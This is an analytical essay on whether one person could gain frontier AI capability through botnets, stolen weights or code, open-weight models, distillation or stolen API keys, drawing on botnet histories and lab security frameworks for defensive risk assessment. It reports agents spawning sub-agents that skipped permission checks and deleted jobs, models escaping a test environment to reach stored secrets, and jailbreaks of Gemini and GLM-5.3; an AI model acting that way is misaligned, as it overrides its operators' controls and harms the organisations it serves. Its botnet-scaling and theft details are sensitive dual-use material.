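The 30 days is an assumption. The best evidence on the real rate comes from Conficker, whose operators abandoned it after defenders took over, so nobody was adding machines. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the takeover. The number therefore halved roughly every two years, starting from the 5.5 million addresses of July 2009. This estimate is loose because it compares addresses with machines, but it suggests that owners can ignore an infection for years.

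But Conficker was idle for most of those years and gave owners little reason to act. They would notice a training botnet much sooner, so the two-year figure is too favourable to the attacker. It is hard to tell whether 30 days is too short or too long without an example of a botnet that worked home PCs as hard as training would.

Real botnets have grown much more slowly than 300,000 machines a day. BadBox 2.0 added about 14,000 a day if its growth took two years. Kimwolf reached 1.8 million in about ten weeks, or about 26,000 a day. Conficker reached 4.6 million addresses in about five months, or roughly 30,000 a day. These are averages, and much of Kimwolf's growth came in sudden bursts. But all three botnets took almost any device they could get. If only one PC in ten has a suitable graphics card, an attacker who needs 300,000 gaming PCs a day has to break into 3 million PCs a day.

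With the distribution loss, the base count rises to about 130 million gaming PCs, and all the figures in the table rise tenfold.

Power is less of an obstacle. If 30% of 13 million machines run at any one time and each draws an extra 200 watts, the total is about 0.8 gigawatts, nearly two thirds of the 1.25 gigawatts that Colossus 2 has for its computing equipment. The machines would draw this from millions of household sockets, so the hijacker would not have to wait for a grid connection, as a company would if it wanted that much power in one place. The load on any single power station or local network would not be unusual. With 130 million machines, the draw would be about 8 gigawatts, still widely spread.

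### How botnets come to an end

Defenders usually stop a botnet by taking away the operator's control, without removing the malware from the machines. The machines get their instructions from particular internet addresses or servers. In a technique called sinkholing, courts, domain registrars and hosting companies can hand these over to investigators, who then receive the machines' messages in place of the operator.

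The infected machines stay infected, and other criminals often take them. After the Oregon arrest, rival operators rushed to seize the 95,000 freed machines, and Aisuru got more than a quarter of them. Cleaning machines is much harder than cutting them off. Several countries set up national centres to help people remove malware, but Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. People even seem to have replaced old Windows XP computers faster than they removed Conficker.

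Losing control of the machines would be enough to stop a training run. An attacker who had saved a recent copy of the weights could resume later, but only after capturing another 13 million machines.

Botnets that attack people tend to attract investigators quickly. Authorities seized Kimwolf's servers in March 2026, about five months after it appeared. Its attacks had hit US Department of Defense IP addresses, which brought in military investigators. More than 20 companies and organisations also helped with the operation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

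Closing the security hole a botnet spreads through can hurt it as much as seizing its servers. In January 2026, Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf was using to spread, and dozens of companies fixed it. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the botnet then broke into much smaller pieces. Aisuru, the botnet that first spread Kimwolf, had been active since late 2024 (Krebs on Security, 2026), so it survived for more than a year despite launching a series of record-breaking attacks.

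Quieter botnets have lasted longer. The 911 S5 network ran for eight years, and investigators first took an interest in it because its customers were using stolen credit cards at an online shop for US military personnel. Sality had been active since at least 2003 when police and security companies disrupted it in August 2026. Its machines passed instructions to one another, so there was no central server to seize, and the security company CrowdStrike called the operation its most complex takeover ever. But Sality had shrunk by then. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that the operation cut off just over 15,000 computers, compared with a million at the botnet's peak.

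A training botnet would not attack or defraud anyone, so it would avoid the kinds of complaints that exposed Kimwolf and 911 S5. Its use of processor time would expose it instead, which makes mining botnets the nearest comparison. One of them, ShadowRay 2.0, may have been active for 14 months before Oligo described it. Nearly all these networks lasted longer than the 100 days of the training run. An attacker might well hold some machines for that long, but no one has held as many powerful machines as the run would need.

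Operators have also recovered from shutdowns. Defenders shut down the Mariposa botnet on 23 December 2009. A month later, its leader bribed an employee at a domain registrar and got the botnet back for three days (ICANN, 2010). He used it to attack one of the companies that had shut it down. While trying to regain control, he made a mistake that revealed his identity, and police arrested him within weeks. When GitHub, a site for sharing software, blocked the account behind ShadowRay 2.0, the attackers opened another within two hours.

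According to Google, operators who rent out household internet connections buy capacity from their competitors after a takedown. A hijacker could similarly rent machines that other criminals had already captured. Kimwolf, 911 S5 and XCPE all sold access to their devices. Renting would save the work of breaking in, but it would cost money and more people would know about the project. It also wouldn't help much with the shortage of graphics cards, since these sellers mostly deal in internet connections.

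### Whether AI changes what one person can do

AI has made running a botnet much less work. Trend Micro obtained a month of records from spring 2026 in which a Russian-speaking criminal ran a botnet by typing requests in ordinary language to Gemini, Google's AI model. Gemini moved the botnet to a new server in six minutes, fixed the faults that followed and made 59 suggestions without being asked. It wrote 89% of the text in the records.

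That botnet had eight computers, all in one dental clinic. When the criminal asked Gemini for a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible, it refused and he gave up. He had already got around the model's safety rules for other tasks, so a more persistent or skilled attacker might have obtained the program, as might someone using a model with weaker safeguards.

Faster recovery could matter more to an attacker than the labour saved. If the attacker can replace a seized server in minutes, defenders gain little by seizing servers one at a time. Defenders would have to cut off every way the hijacked machines can reach the attacker, as they did with Conficker and Sality.

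Attackers have also used AI to break into machines faster. In ten days, an AI-assisted campaign took more than 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers (Fadilpašić, 2026, *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*). That is 1,900 servers a day, less than a hundredth of the 300,000 machines that a botnet of gaming PCs would need. A stolen login also doesn't always let an attacker use the hardware.

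An attacker who hijacked 1,900 servers a day would reach 24,000 in under two weeks, but would struggle to find that many with eight H100s each, because most servers have no graphics processor. The attackers behind ShadowRay 2.0 were hunting for AI hardware and, judging by the style of their code, had used AI to write much of it. Defenders who worry about hijacked computing power should start with exposed AI clusters, because each machine there has the computing power of hundreds of home PCs.

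Labour doesn't seem to have been the main limit on the size of botnets, though. The three men behind Mariposa ran it without advanced skills in 2009, and the 911 S5 network had reached millions of PCs before today's AI models existed. AI could help a lone attacker find weaknesses, write software, manage the machines and perhaps do much of the engineering for the training run. But hijacked television boxes would still lack fast graphics cards, and home PCs would still have slower connections than machines in a data centre.

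## Stealing model weights or code instead

Someone who stole the weights of a frontier model could run it on about 16 data-centre chips, while training such a model in 100 days takes about 195,000. Stealing the code would save much less computing power, because the thief would still have to train the model. Leading labs protect their weights far better than most people protect a home PC, but a thief has to get past that protection only once. As of December 2026, no theft of a current frontier model's weights appears to be publicly known.

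### What a thief gets from the weights

Leading labs seldom publish the size of their models, so this calculation uses a round trillion parameters:

1. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take up 10¹² bytes, which is 1 terabyte.
2. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes.
3. Two servers have 1,280 gigabytes. That holds the weights and leaves 280 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

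The training run needs about 12,000 times as many chips as the two servers. At $3 per chip per hour, renting the servers would cost about $1,150 a day, compared with $14 million a day for the training run.

The model's exact size matters little. Running a model with ten trillion parameters would take 16 servers, or 128 chips, and training would still take about 1,500 times as many chips. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would fit the trillion-parameter model on a single server, usually with some loss of quality. Hijacked gaming PCs could also hold the model, since 84 graphics cards with 12 gigabytes each have just over a terabyte of memory in total, but it would run slowly over home connections.

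Two servers with 16 H100s in total would be plenty for one person. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. At 10% utilisation, the two servers could produce about 1,600 tokens, or 1,200 words, a second if they processed many requests together. The thief could keep dozens of AI agents working at once, but could not offer the model to a billion users as OpenAI does.

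RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists only two things a thief would need besides the weights: the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

The thief would also escape the safeguards that a lab runs as separate software on its own servers. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in its review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which is offered by invitation only. The difference is that Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests. Anyone who copied its weights would have the restricted model without those filters.

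### What a thief gets from the code

Code is valuable mainly for the methods it contains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 report, compares stealing weights with stealing methods. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they give the thief only one model. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and skills to use it.

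Stealing better methods would reduce the number of machines an attacker needs. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, close to a threefold reduction each year. Epoch AI also uses a factor of three. If the stolen methods were a year ahead of the attacker's own, C would fall to a third and the base count would drop from 12.9 million gaming PCs to 4.3 million.

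| What the attacker steals | H100s needed | Gaming PCs needed | Gaming PCs, with distribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 195,000 | 13 million | 130 million |
| Methods one year ahead | 65,000 | 4.3 million | 33 million |
| Methods two years ahead | 22,000 | 1.4 million | 8 million |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 16 | at least 84 | – |

The last column assumes 1,000 machines per replica. The saving there is almost fourfold for each year, because a smaller network has fewer replicas and so wastes less of its computation.

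A two-year lead is probably unrealistic. Other developers often find the same method independently, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks. The threefold rate also comes from data that end in 2023. However, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, so the most efficient lab's methods could reduce the compute needed by more than a factor of three.

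The table also favors the attacker, because its first row is based on someone who can already train as efficiently as xAI trained Grok 4. An attacker who knew only the published methods would probably need well over 13 million machines, and stolen code might only reduce the number to 13 million.

DeepSeek shows how far good methods can replace hardware. Its models from late 2024 and early 2025 competed with leading American models on several tests, despite being trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. But that figure excludes earlier research, and analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A lone attacker with DeepSeek's methods would still lack comparable hardware.

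Methods that developers apply after the first stage of training are an exception. They can improve a model considerably at low cost, and an individual could use them on a model whose weights are already public. These methods may be the most useful thing a lone attacker could get from a lab's code, because the attacker wouldn't need to do the large training run.

### Which attackers a lab can stop

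Labs and security researchers still use the security scale that RAND proposed in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, then described five levels of security, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

| Class | People and time | Budget | What the matching security level adds |
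|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one person with some security experience, for several days | up to $1,000 | commercial security products, multi-step logins, a log of who uses sensitive files |
| 2 | one broadly capable professional, for several weeks | up to $10,000 | weights on servers only, never on laptops; reviews by outside specialists |
| 3 | ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | up to $1 million | access only through software that makes copying harder; checks on insiders; two independent layers of security |
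| 4 | 100 specialists with state support, for a year | up to $10 million | isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists with state support, for years | up to $1 billion | no network connection to the outside, except for models in use; eight layers |

A lone outsider belongs in class 1 or 2. A lone insider belongs in class 3, because their access makes up for their lack of money and staff. Level 2 should therefore stop most lone outsiders, but it doesn't account for insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. A lab needs level 3 to be reasonably safe from any single person.

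The levels come from expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against real attackers of each class. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but not on the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts also disagreed about whether a lab must cut the number of people authorised to use the weights to a few tens at most. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure otherwise, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

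In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could reach security level 5. Security researchers have since written a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out what a lab would need to reach that level.

RAND's classes measure an attacker's labour in people, which is a worse guide now that AI can do part of the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the 2024 definitions unchanged. An individual who directs capable AI agents may get as much done as the ten professionals in class 3. Level 2 therefore probably stops fewer individuals than it did in 2024. Level 3 should still stop most of them, because they would lack the million-dollar budget and attack infrastructure that class 3 assumes.

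Methods are harder to guard than weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few closely watched servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. In 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to rate possible ways of stealing a lab's methods. The experts judged several feasible even for class 1 attackers, mostly because they depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Staff worried the experts most, since an employee can unintentionally give away a valuable idea in conversation.

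### What labs say about their own protection

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced measures to protect its model weights from thieves who don't work for a state. The measures included limits on how much data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions.

By August 2026, the company's list had grown to ten controls, according to ai.rud.is. They include hardware keys for logging in, a ban on unapproved software, separate network zones, and hourly identity checks for staff with special access to cloud systems. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten from the public version of its risk report and did not identify which six.

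According to the same report, the controls are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new combinations of unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop attackers of that kind. Its goal is close to level 3 on RAND's scale, but falls short of that level against the most capable insiders. A lone outsider falls well within what Anthropic says it can stop.

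Anthropic's safety policy is slightly more demanding. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version requires the company to protect against insiders. It also recommends, with reference to RAND's level 4, that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's own requirement seems to cover only ordinary insiders, since the August report excludes sophisticated ones.

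Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company concluded in early April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. This was because its Mythos model had become attractive to well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more AI agents, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts still have access, so outsiders can't compare the number with the few tens that some of RAND's experts wanted.

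Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 is less specific. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the filing warns models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, lists cyber threats among the China-related risks in the filing. Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how well the weights are protected.

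Some evidence suggests that labs fall short of these goals. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. A lab that does this fails to meet RAND's level 2, whatever other protections it has.

ai.rud.is picks out two weaknesses in how Anthropic watches its own AI agents. A member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing the monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic had fixed only some by the time of the report. In a separate incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic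 learned of the agents only because of the deletion. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everything that happens on sensitive clusters. Neither case involved a theft. They matter here because an intruder who quietly copied files, unlike an agent that deletes jobs, would leave no obvious damage to reveal them.

OpenAI had a more serious failure in the summer of 2026, when its models escaped from a closed test environment through an unknown software flaw. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that besides breaking into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, they entered OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, a term that usually means passwords and access keys. The models had an advantage over an outside attacker because they started inside the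 company. But they had no human insider's help, and a lone attacker might be able to use models of similar ability.

### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked permanently. The first was Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Nobody had to break into the developer's systems in either case, because Meta had given LLaMA's weights to outside researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers. Both leaks show that a lab can't recover weights once they are public, but they are little evidence of how hard it is to steal weights that a lab keeps to itself.

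In the best-known insider case, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, in March 2024 with copying hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. They accused him of taking the files over about a year while secretly working with Chinese companies. Google apparently didn't notice for months. The charges did not include taking a model's weights.

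Outsiders have repeatedly stolen code from large technology companies. RAND's examples include the group Lapsus$, which took source code from Microsoft in 2022, and the intruders who broke into Google and other American companies in Operation Aurora. Microsoft and Google had both invested heavily in security.

OpenAI has had a smaller theft of this kind. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had entered the company's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The intruder did not reach the more strongly protected systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, one person stole some of a leading lab's methods.

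The contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 fall between insiders and outsiders. They worked for companies that label data for Anthropic, and they used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key that let them send requests to the model. They had access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of finding out and says that nobody reached the weights or customers' data, ai.rud.is reports. The contractors could use a restricted model for a while, but they did not get a copy of it.

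Data can also leak by accident. In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers posted a link to share some models and training data with the public, but the link also exposed 38 terabytes of internal files, including passwords and private messages. It still worked in June 2023, when the security company Wiz reported it to Microsoft. The exposed files took up as much space as 38 copies of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter.

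The lack of a publicly known theft is only modest evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that most attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and advanced intruders often go unnoticed for years. A state that stole a frontier model would want to keep it secret. An individual might too, but would have more reason to sell the weights, publish them or boast about the theft. So the public record is probably a better guide to thefts by individuals than to thefts by states.

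### One strong defence against millions of weak ones

A hijacker can fail on almost every attempt, because the owner of any one PC is unlikely to investigate. The difficulty is the scale, since capturing 13 million gaming PCs takes about 1.3 billion attempts if one in a hundred succeeds. The hijacker also has to keep the whole network running for 100 days, and defenders can end the project at any point in that time.

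A thief needs to succeed only once, and to stay unnoticed only until the copy is out. Afterwards the lab can change its passwords and call the police, but it can't take back the weights. Failure is worse for the thief than for the hijacker, though, because the lab may respond to a single detected attempt by closing the way in and looking for the person responsible.

The layers in RAND's levels give a rough idea of the odds. Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each independent layer without detection:

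- Level 3 has two layers, so the chance of success is 1 in 100.
- Level 4 has four, so the chance is 1 in 10,000.
- Level 5 has eight, so the chance is 1 in 100 million.

The 10% is an illustration, and real layers are never fully independent, because an insider is already past some of them and one flaw in widely used software may let an attacker through several. But the calculation shows why the answer differs for an attacker and for a defender. At level 3, any one attacker would probably fail, but if 100 such attackers each tried once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At level 4, it would be about 1%.

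Hijacking has no such effect, because a hundred people who each tried to capture 13 million gaming PCs would be competing for the same machines.

A lab's protection also consists of many defences rather than one. RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery, and stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a thief who found a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine could bypass the protection around every other copy. Even in a strong system, a thief needs to beat only the weakest part, so the lab has to find that part first.

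Several trends favour the thief. Experts in both RAND studies regarded insiders as a major risk, and a fast-growing lab has more of them. AI has made it easier to find software flaws. Labs are also spreading their work over more data centres and cloud companies, whose security varies. Anthropic expects the motive for theft to grow too. ai.rud.is notes in its review that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as labs check their customers more carefully and make their models harder to copy through ordinary use.

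Labs can use AI as well. Anthropic has its own models look for weaknesses in the closed environments where it trains and tests them. A lab has an advantage because it can use its newest model before outsiders can, but this helps only if staff fix the flaws as fast as the model finds them.

The size of the weights also helps the defender. In the earlier example, two servers running a trillion-parameter model produce 1,600 tokens a second, or 6.4 kilobytes of text at about 4 bytes per token. If the lab limited outgoing data from those servers to ten times that rate, a terabyte would take about six months to transfer, giving the lab a long time to notice.

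Such limits are harder to apply to everything a lab does. A billion users who each received 1,000 tokens a day would get 4 terabytes of text in total, so a limit on the lab's total output would have to exceed the size of the weights. Researchers also need to move large files between systems. That may be part of why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Anthropic has used them since 2025, which suggests that a lab can at least operate with them.

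Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect code. A training program of 50,000 lines, at roughly 50 bytes a line, is 2.5 megabytes and could be sent out in about 40 seconds under the limit in the example. The most valuable ideas are smaller still, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how much an idea is worth and how easy it is to protect. A lone thief is therefore more likely to succeed in stealing a lab's methods than its weights, but would still need millions of gaming PCs to train a frontier model with them.

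## Open-weight models, copied answers and stolen accounts

Anyone can download a model that is about three months behind the best closed ones and run it on 24 rented H100s for about $1,700 a day. For almost any purpose a lone attacker might have, that is easier than training a model on millions of hijacked PCs. Training a model on a closed model's answers and using stolen accounts also take little hardware. But a model trained on copied answers is usually worse than the original, and an attacker loses access to a stolen account when its owner notices.

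### How far behind open-weight models are

The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a general index of AI ability was Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, when he made the calculation, and it will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. Four other leading open releases since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind when they appeared.

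The lag in cybersecurity looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index built from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The best open model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare that with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. GLM-5.3 had therefore passed the best closed model from seven months earlier but not the one from six months earlier. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

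The two figures differ partly because they cover different subjects, and partly because Epoch AI published its figure almost three weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so it measured an older leading open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as that closed model, which dates from June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

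Open models are also not always furthest behind in cybersecurity. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. It was therefore about six months behind in general ability and four months behind in cybersecurity.

Three months is probably too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

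Open-weight models also seem to lag behind the best closed models on practical work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks taken from its own staff's jobs, such as analysing data and drafting short reports. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models handled well-defined tasks fairly well, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

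A model can also be much weaker at one skill than its general score suggests. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind by Raschka's measure when its weights came out. But Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

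Raschka also counts only models the public can use. He notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag behind a lab's best model longer than the lag behind its best product.

Some evidence favours the open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The tests probably understated the open models' abilities slightly, because nobody had tuned the set-up for them. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 53. Overall, the evidence suggests a gap of three to seven months on most tests and perhaps longer in real work.

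### What it takes to run or adapt one

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 more training, so the two should be the same size. The investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Three servers, each with eight H100s, have 1.92 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which leaves about 500 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

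Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, takes more memory. If an attacker retrains every weight, each one needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its correction, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that the training software keeps. A model with 2.8 trillion weights would need 44.8 terabytes, the entire memory of 560 H100s.

A method that needs less memory leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In a layer with 8,000 × 8,000 weights, changing every weight separately would take 64 million numbers. The add-on instead represents the changes as the product of two thin grids, 8,000 × 16 and 16 × 8,000, which together hold 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. If the same share applied to the whole model, the add-on would have 11 billion parameters and need about 180 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. Adding the original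 weights, stored at 8 bits each, brings the total to about 3 terabytes.

| Task | Memory for the model | H100s | Rent per day at $3 per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it at 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 24 | $1,700 |
| Run it at 8 bits | 2.8 terabytes | 40 | $2,900 |
| Train a small add-on | 3 terabytes | 48 | $3,500 |
| Retrain every weight | 44.8 terabytes | at least 560 | at least $40,000 |
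| Train a frontier model from scratch in 100 days | – | 195,000 | $14 million |

Training an add-on with 100 million tokens of examples would take at most 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is about a 300,000th of Grok 4's training compute. At 30% utilisation, 48 H100s could do it in about 33 hours, for less than $5,000 in rent. An attacker would probably find it harder to collect good examples than to find the chips.

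An attacker who doesn't need to change the model can pay Moonshot to run it. Willison gives the price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the $1,700 spent on a day's rent would buy about 170 million output tokens. But Moonshot can see the requests and close the account, which it couldn't do if the attacker ran a copy on their own servers.

AISI points out that safeguards built into a model are often easy to remove once someone has the weights, and that a developer can't recall copies. Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance when it tested other recent open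 models.

Those models can do difficult technical work. In a test listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The copier starts with a weaker model, sends the stronger one a large number of questions, and saves the answers. Software then adjusts the weaker model's weights to make those answers more likely. For a question x and an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, training reduces this quantity:

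loss = −(1 ÷ T) × Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability the weaker model gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The loss would be zero if the weaker model gave every token a probability of 1.

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They have an advantage over outsiders because they can see the probability the large model gives every possible token, while a customer usually sees only the tokens in the output. Labs also hide most of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and that reasoning is valuable training material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active from early July 2026, that manipulated the company's models into revealing this reasoning. The operators did not break into OpenAI's databases or break its encryption.

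Anthropic has published the most figures on copying through false accounts:

| Disclosed | Accused | False accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | about 24,000 | over 16 million | – |
| June 2026 | people linked to Alibaba | about 25,000 | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 3,500 at the peak | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |

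The February figures are from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The June figures are from a letter to two US senators, which 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) describes. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports the September figures. The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

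The accounts became much busier. The 25,000 accounts in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day each. At the later peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 3,500 accounts would have averaged about 850 each.

Three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, have similarly accused six China-based companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

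Sources disagree about how much the copying helped. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own changes in model design. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro is the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after American labs had tightened their defences. The timing is only weak evidence, since a company could still train on answers it had collected earlier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its rivals' progress as copying.

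Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new defences cut the amount of data distillers could collect by around 90% to 99%.

A lone attacker could distil on a much smaller scale. Suppose they collect a million answers of 1,000 tokens each and use them to train a model with 32 billion parameters:

1. The answers contain a billion tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Willison's comparison, so at $20 per million tokens of output they would cost about $20,000.
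2. Training takes 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
3. At 30% utilisation, that is about 180 hours on one H100, or $540 in rent.

The answers would cost almost 40 times as much as the computing power, so a botnet would save the attacker very little.

The result would be a better small model, but far from a copy of Claude. Training on answers improves a model mainly at the kinds of question the copier asked, and a small model can't hold everything a large one has learned. Anthropic says distilled models are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. An attacker might prefer a model without safeguards, but could get one more easily by downloading an open model. If the accusations against Chinese companies are right, those companies have already copied answers on a scale no individual could match, and several of them publish their models' weights.

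### Stolen accounts and exposed servers

A stolen account can give an attacker a great deal of computing for a short time. In March 2026, a thief stole an API key from the AI evaluator METR. An API key is a code that lets software send requests to a model at the key owner's expense. A researcher had put the key on a personal server, which a programming error left open to the internet for several days. According to METR (2026), the thief used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits.

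METR was slow to notice because it often sends models huge numbers of requests and was used to seeing error messages about limits. The model's developer had also given METR free credits, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

The theft came to about $29,000 a day, enough to rent roughly 400 H100s at $3 per chip per hour. That is tiny compared with the 195,000 H100s that a frontier training run needs. At the same price, $600,000 would rent that many for about one hour.

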